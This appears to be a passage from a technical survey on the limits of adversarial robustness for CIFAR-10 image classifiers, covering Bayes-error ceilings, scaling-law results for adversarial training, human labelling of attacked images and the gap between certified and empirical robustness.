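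This ceiling is optimistic because it ignores the labels. It assumes the errors can occur wherever they reduce robustness least, whereas a real network makes errors on difficult images that could lie close to many others. A high ceiling therefore shows only that the shape of the distribution doesn't rule out robustness.

### Bayes error and uncertain labels

The lowest published ceiling comes from Bayes error, the error that even the best classifier makes because the data are uncertain. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes it as unavoidable inaccuracy in collecting or labelling samples. If seven people in ten would label a blurred picture "cat" and the other three "dog", the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

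Uncertainty about an image's class causes more errors when the classifier must be robust. Suppose each image is described by a single number, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.9. The best threshold, 0.95, gives an error of 5%. If an attacker can change the number by 0.05, every image of A above 0.90 and every image of B below 1.00 can be misclassified, and the error doubles to 10%. If the classes were 0.2 apart instead, the same attacker couldn't cause any errors with a threshold midway between them.

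Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, developed this into an upper bound on certified accuracy, based on the distribution of each class and the boundaries between classes. They calculated a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 and compared it with published certified accuracies, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Those accuracies are typical of a radius of 2/255. If the ceiling is right, certified training at that radius can improve by at most 2.89 percentage points on the 64.60% that CC-Dist has already reached.

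There is reason to doubt this ceiling. A limit that holds for every classifier must apply to true robust accuracy, whether or not the robustness can be proved. But Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% at 2/255. For the ceiling to hold at that radius, their attack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 5% of the test images. That is possible for one network and one attack, but stronger results at 8/255 make it hard to believe.

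The estimate of how much the classes overlap is the weak point, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs and any estimate from 50,000 images must assume something about the space between them. Separation measurements treat that space as empty, which gives a ceiling of 100%. A method that spreads each class out finds overlap, so its ceiling is lower. This choice is the main reason the two ceilings for CIFAR-10 differ by more than 30 points.

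Requiring robustness to every permitted perturbation also lowers the highest accuracy a classifier can reach. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* studies a weaker requirement, that the classifier be right for most perturbations. It finds that the maximum accuracy then depends on a much smaller neighbourhood around each image, so uncertain labels nearby reduce it less.

### How far adversarial training can go

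Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, approached the ceiling from below, by measuring how robustness improves as networks and training sets grow. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula to the results:

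loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The values of E and B depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

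They used the formula to choose the network size and reached an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, up from a previous best of about 71%. Clean accuracy was 93.68%. They measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Training used 500 million samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The result is six points above Zhang and Sun's ceiling, even though robustness is harder to achieve at 8/255 than at 2/255.

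The formula predicts that adversarial accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the study's best network, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation. It also applies only to one family of networks trained in one way, and a better method could follow a different curve.

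To find out where the remaining 10% comes from, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If people also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four labellers (three people and GPT-4) chose the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like the same wrong class to both the network and most of the people. In the others, no object was recognisable.

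Invalid images thus make up about 7% of the test set, compared with the 21% of MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program successfully altered at 0.3. The two studies used different attacks, but both found that some changes within the usual radii alter what an image shows. This also explains how a perfectly robust classifier can exist in theory even though people fail, since the distance-based classifier would still label an image "horse" after an attacker had turned the horse into something else.

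Some of the images were hard to label even without an attack. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled roughly 11 to 15% of the originals, equivalent to 3 or 4% of the full test set. At 32 by 32 pixels, a distant bird may be only a few dark dots. However, these images were an unusually difficult selection, and labels from three members of the research team aren't enough for a precise estimate.

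The match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly luck. The attack was designed to fool a network, so it doesn't show how people would perform against perturbations designed to fool them. Those might be more effective, in which case the true human figure would be lower.

### The part of the shortfall due to certification

If people can still recognise around 90% of the attacked photographs, the images themselves don't explain why certified accuracy is only 35 to 42% at 8/255. The following table shows what lies between these two figures.

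| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best certified network in CTBENCH | 35.41 |
| SortNet with generated images, certified | 41.78 |
| EDAC on the CTBENCH network, under attack | 42.48 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, under attack | 73.71 |
| Estimate for people, on the same attacked images | 90.46 |

The MNIST certificates cover at least 98.52% of test images at this radius, about 57 points more than SortNet certifies on CIFAR-10. Replacing SortNet with Bartoldson and colleagues' network would close at most 32 of those points, and only if AutoAttack had found every image that can be attacked successfully and a perfect verifier could certify the rest. At least 25 points would remain because the network misclassifies too many images under attack, and no verifier could certify those.

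Much of the 32-point gap between the two kinds of training comes from scale, since the gap was only 7 points in CTBENCH. Larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images then raised adversarial accuracy from 42% to 74%. But the smaller sets of generated images used with SortNet added little to its certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, requiring a proof therefore seems to sacrifice more robustness as networks and training sets grow. Small networks lose little, but large ones trained on abundant data can be much more robust without a proof. It is unknown whether certified training would benefit as much from 500 million images, since the L-infinity methods compared here used far fewer.
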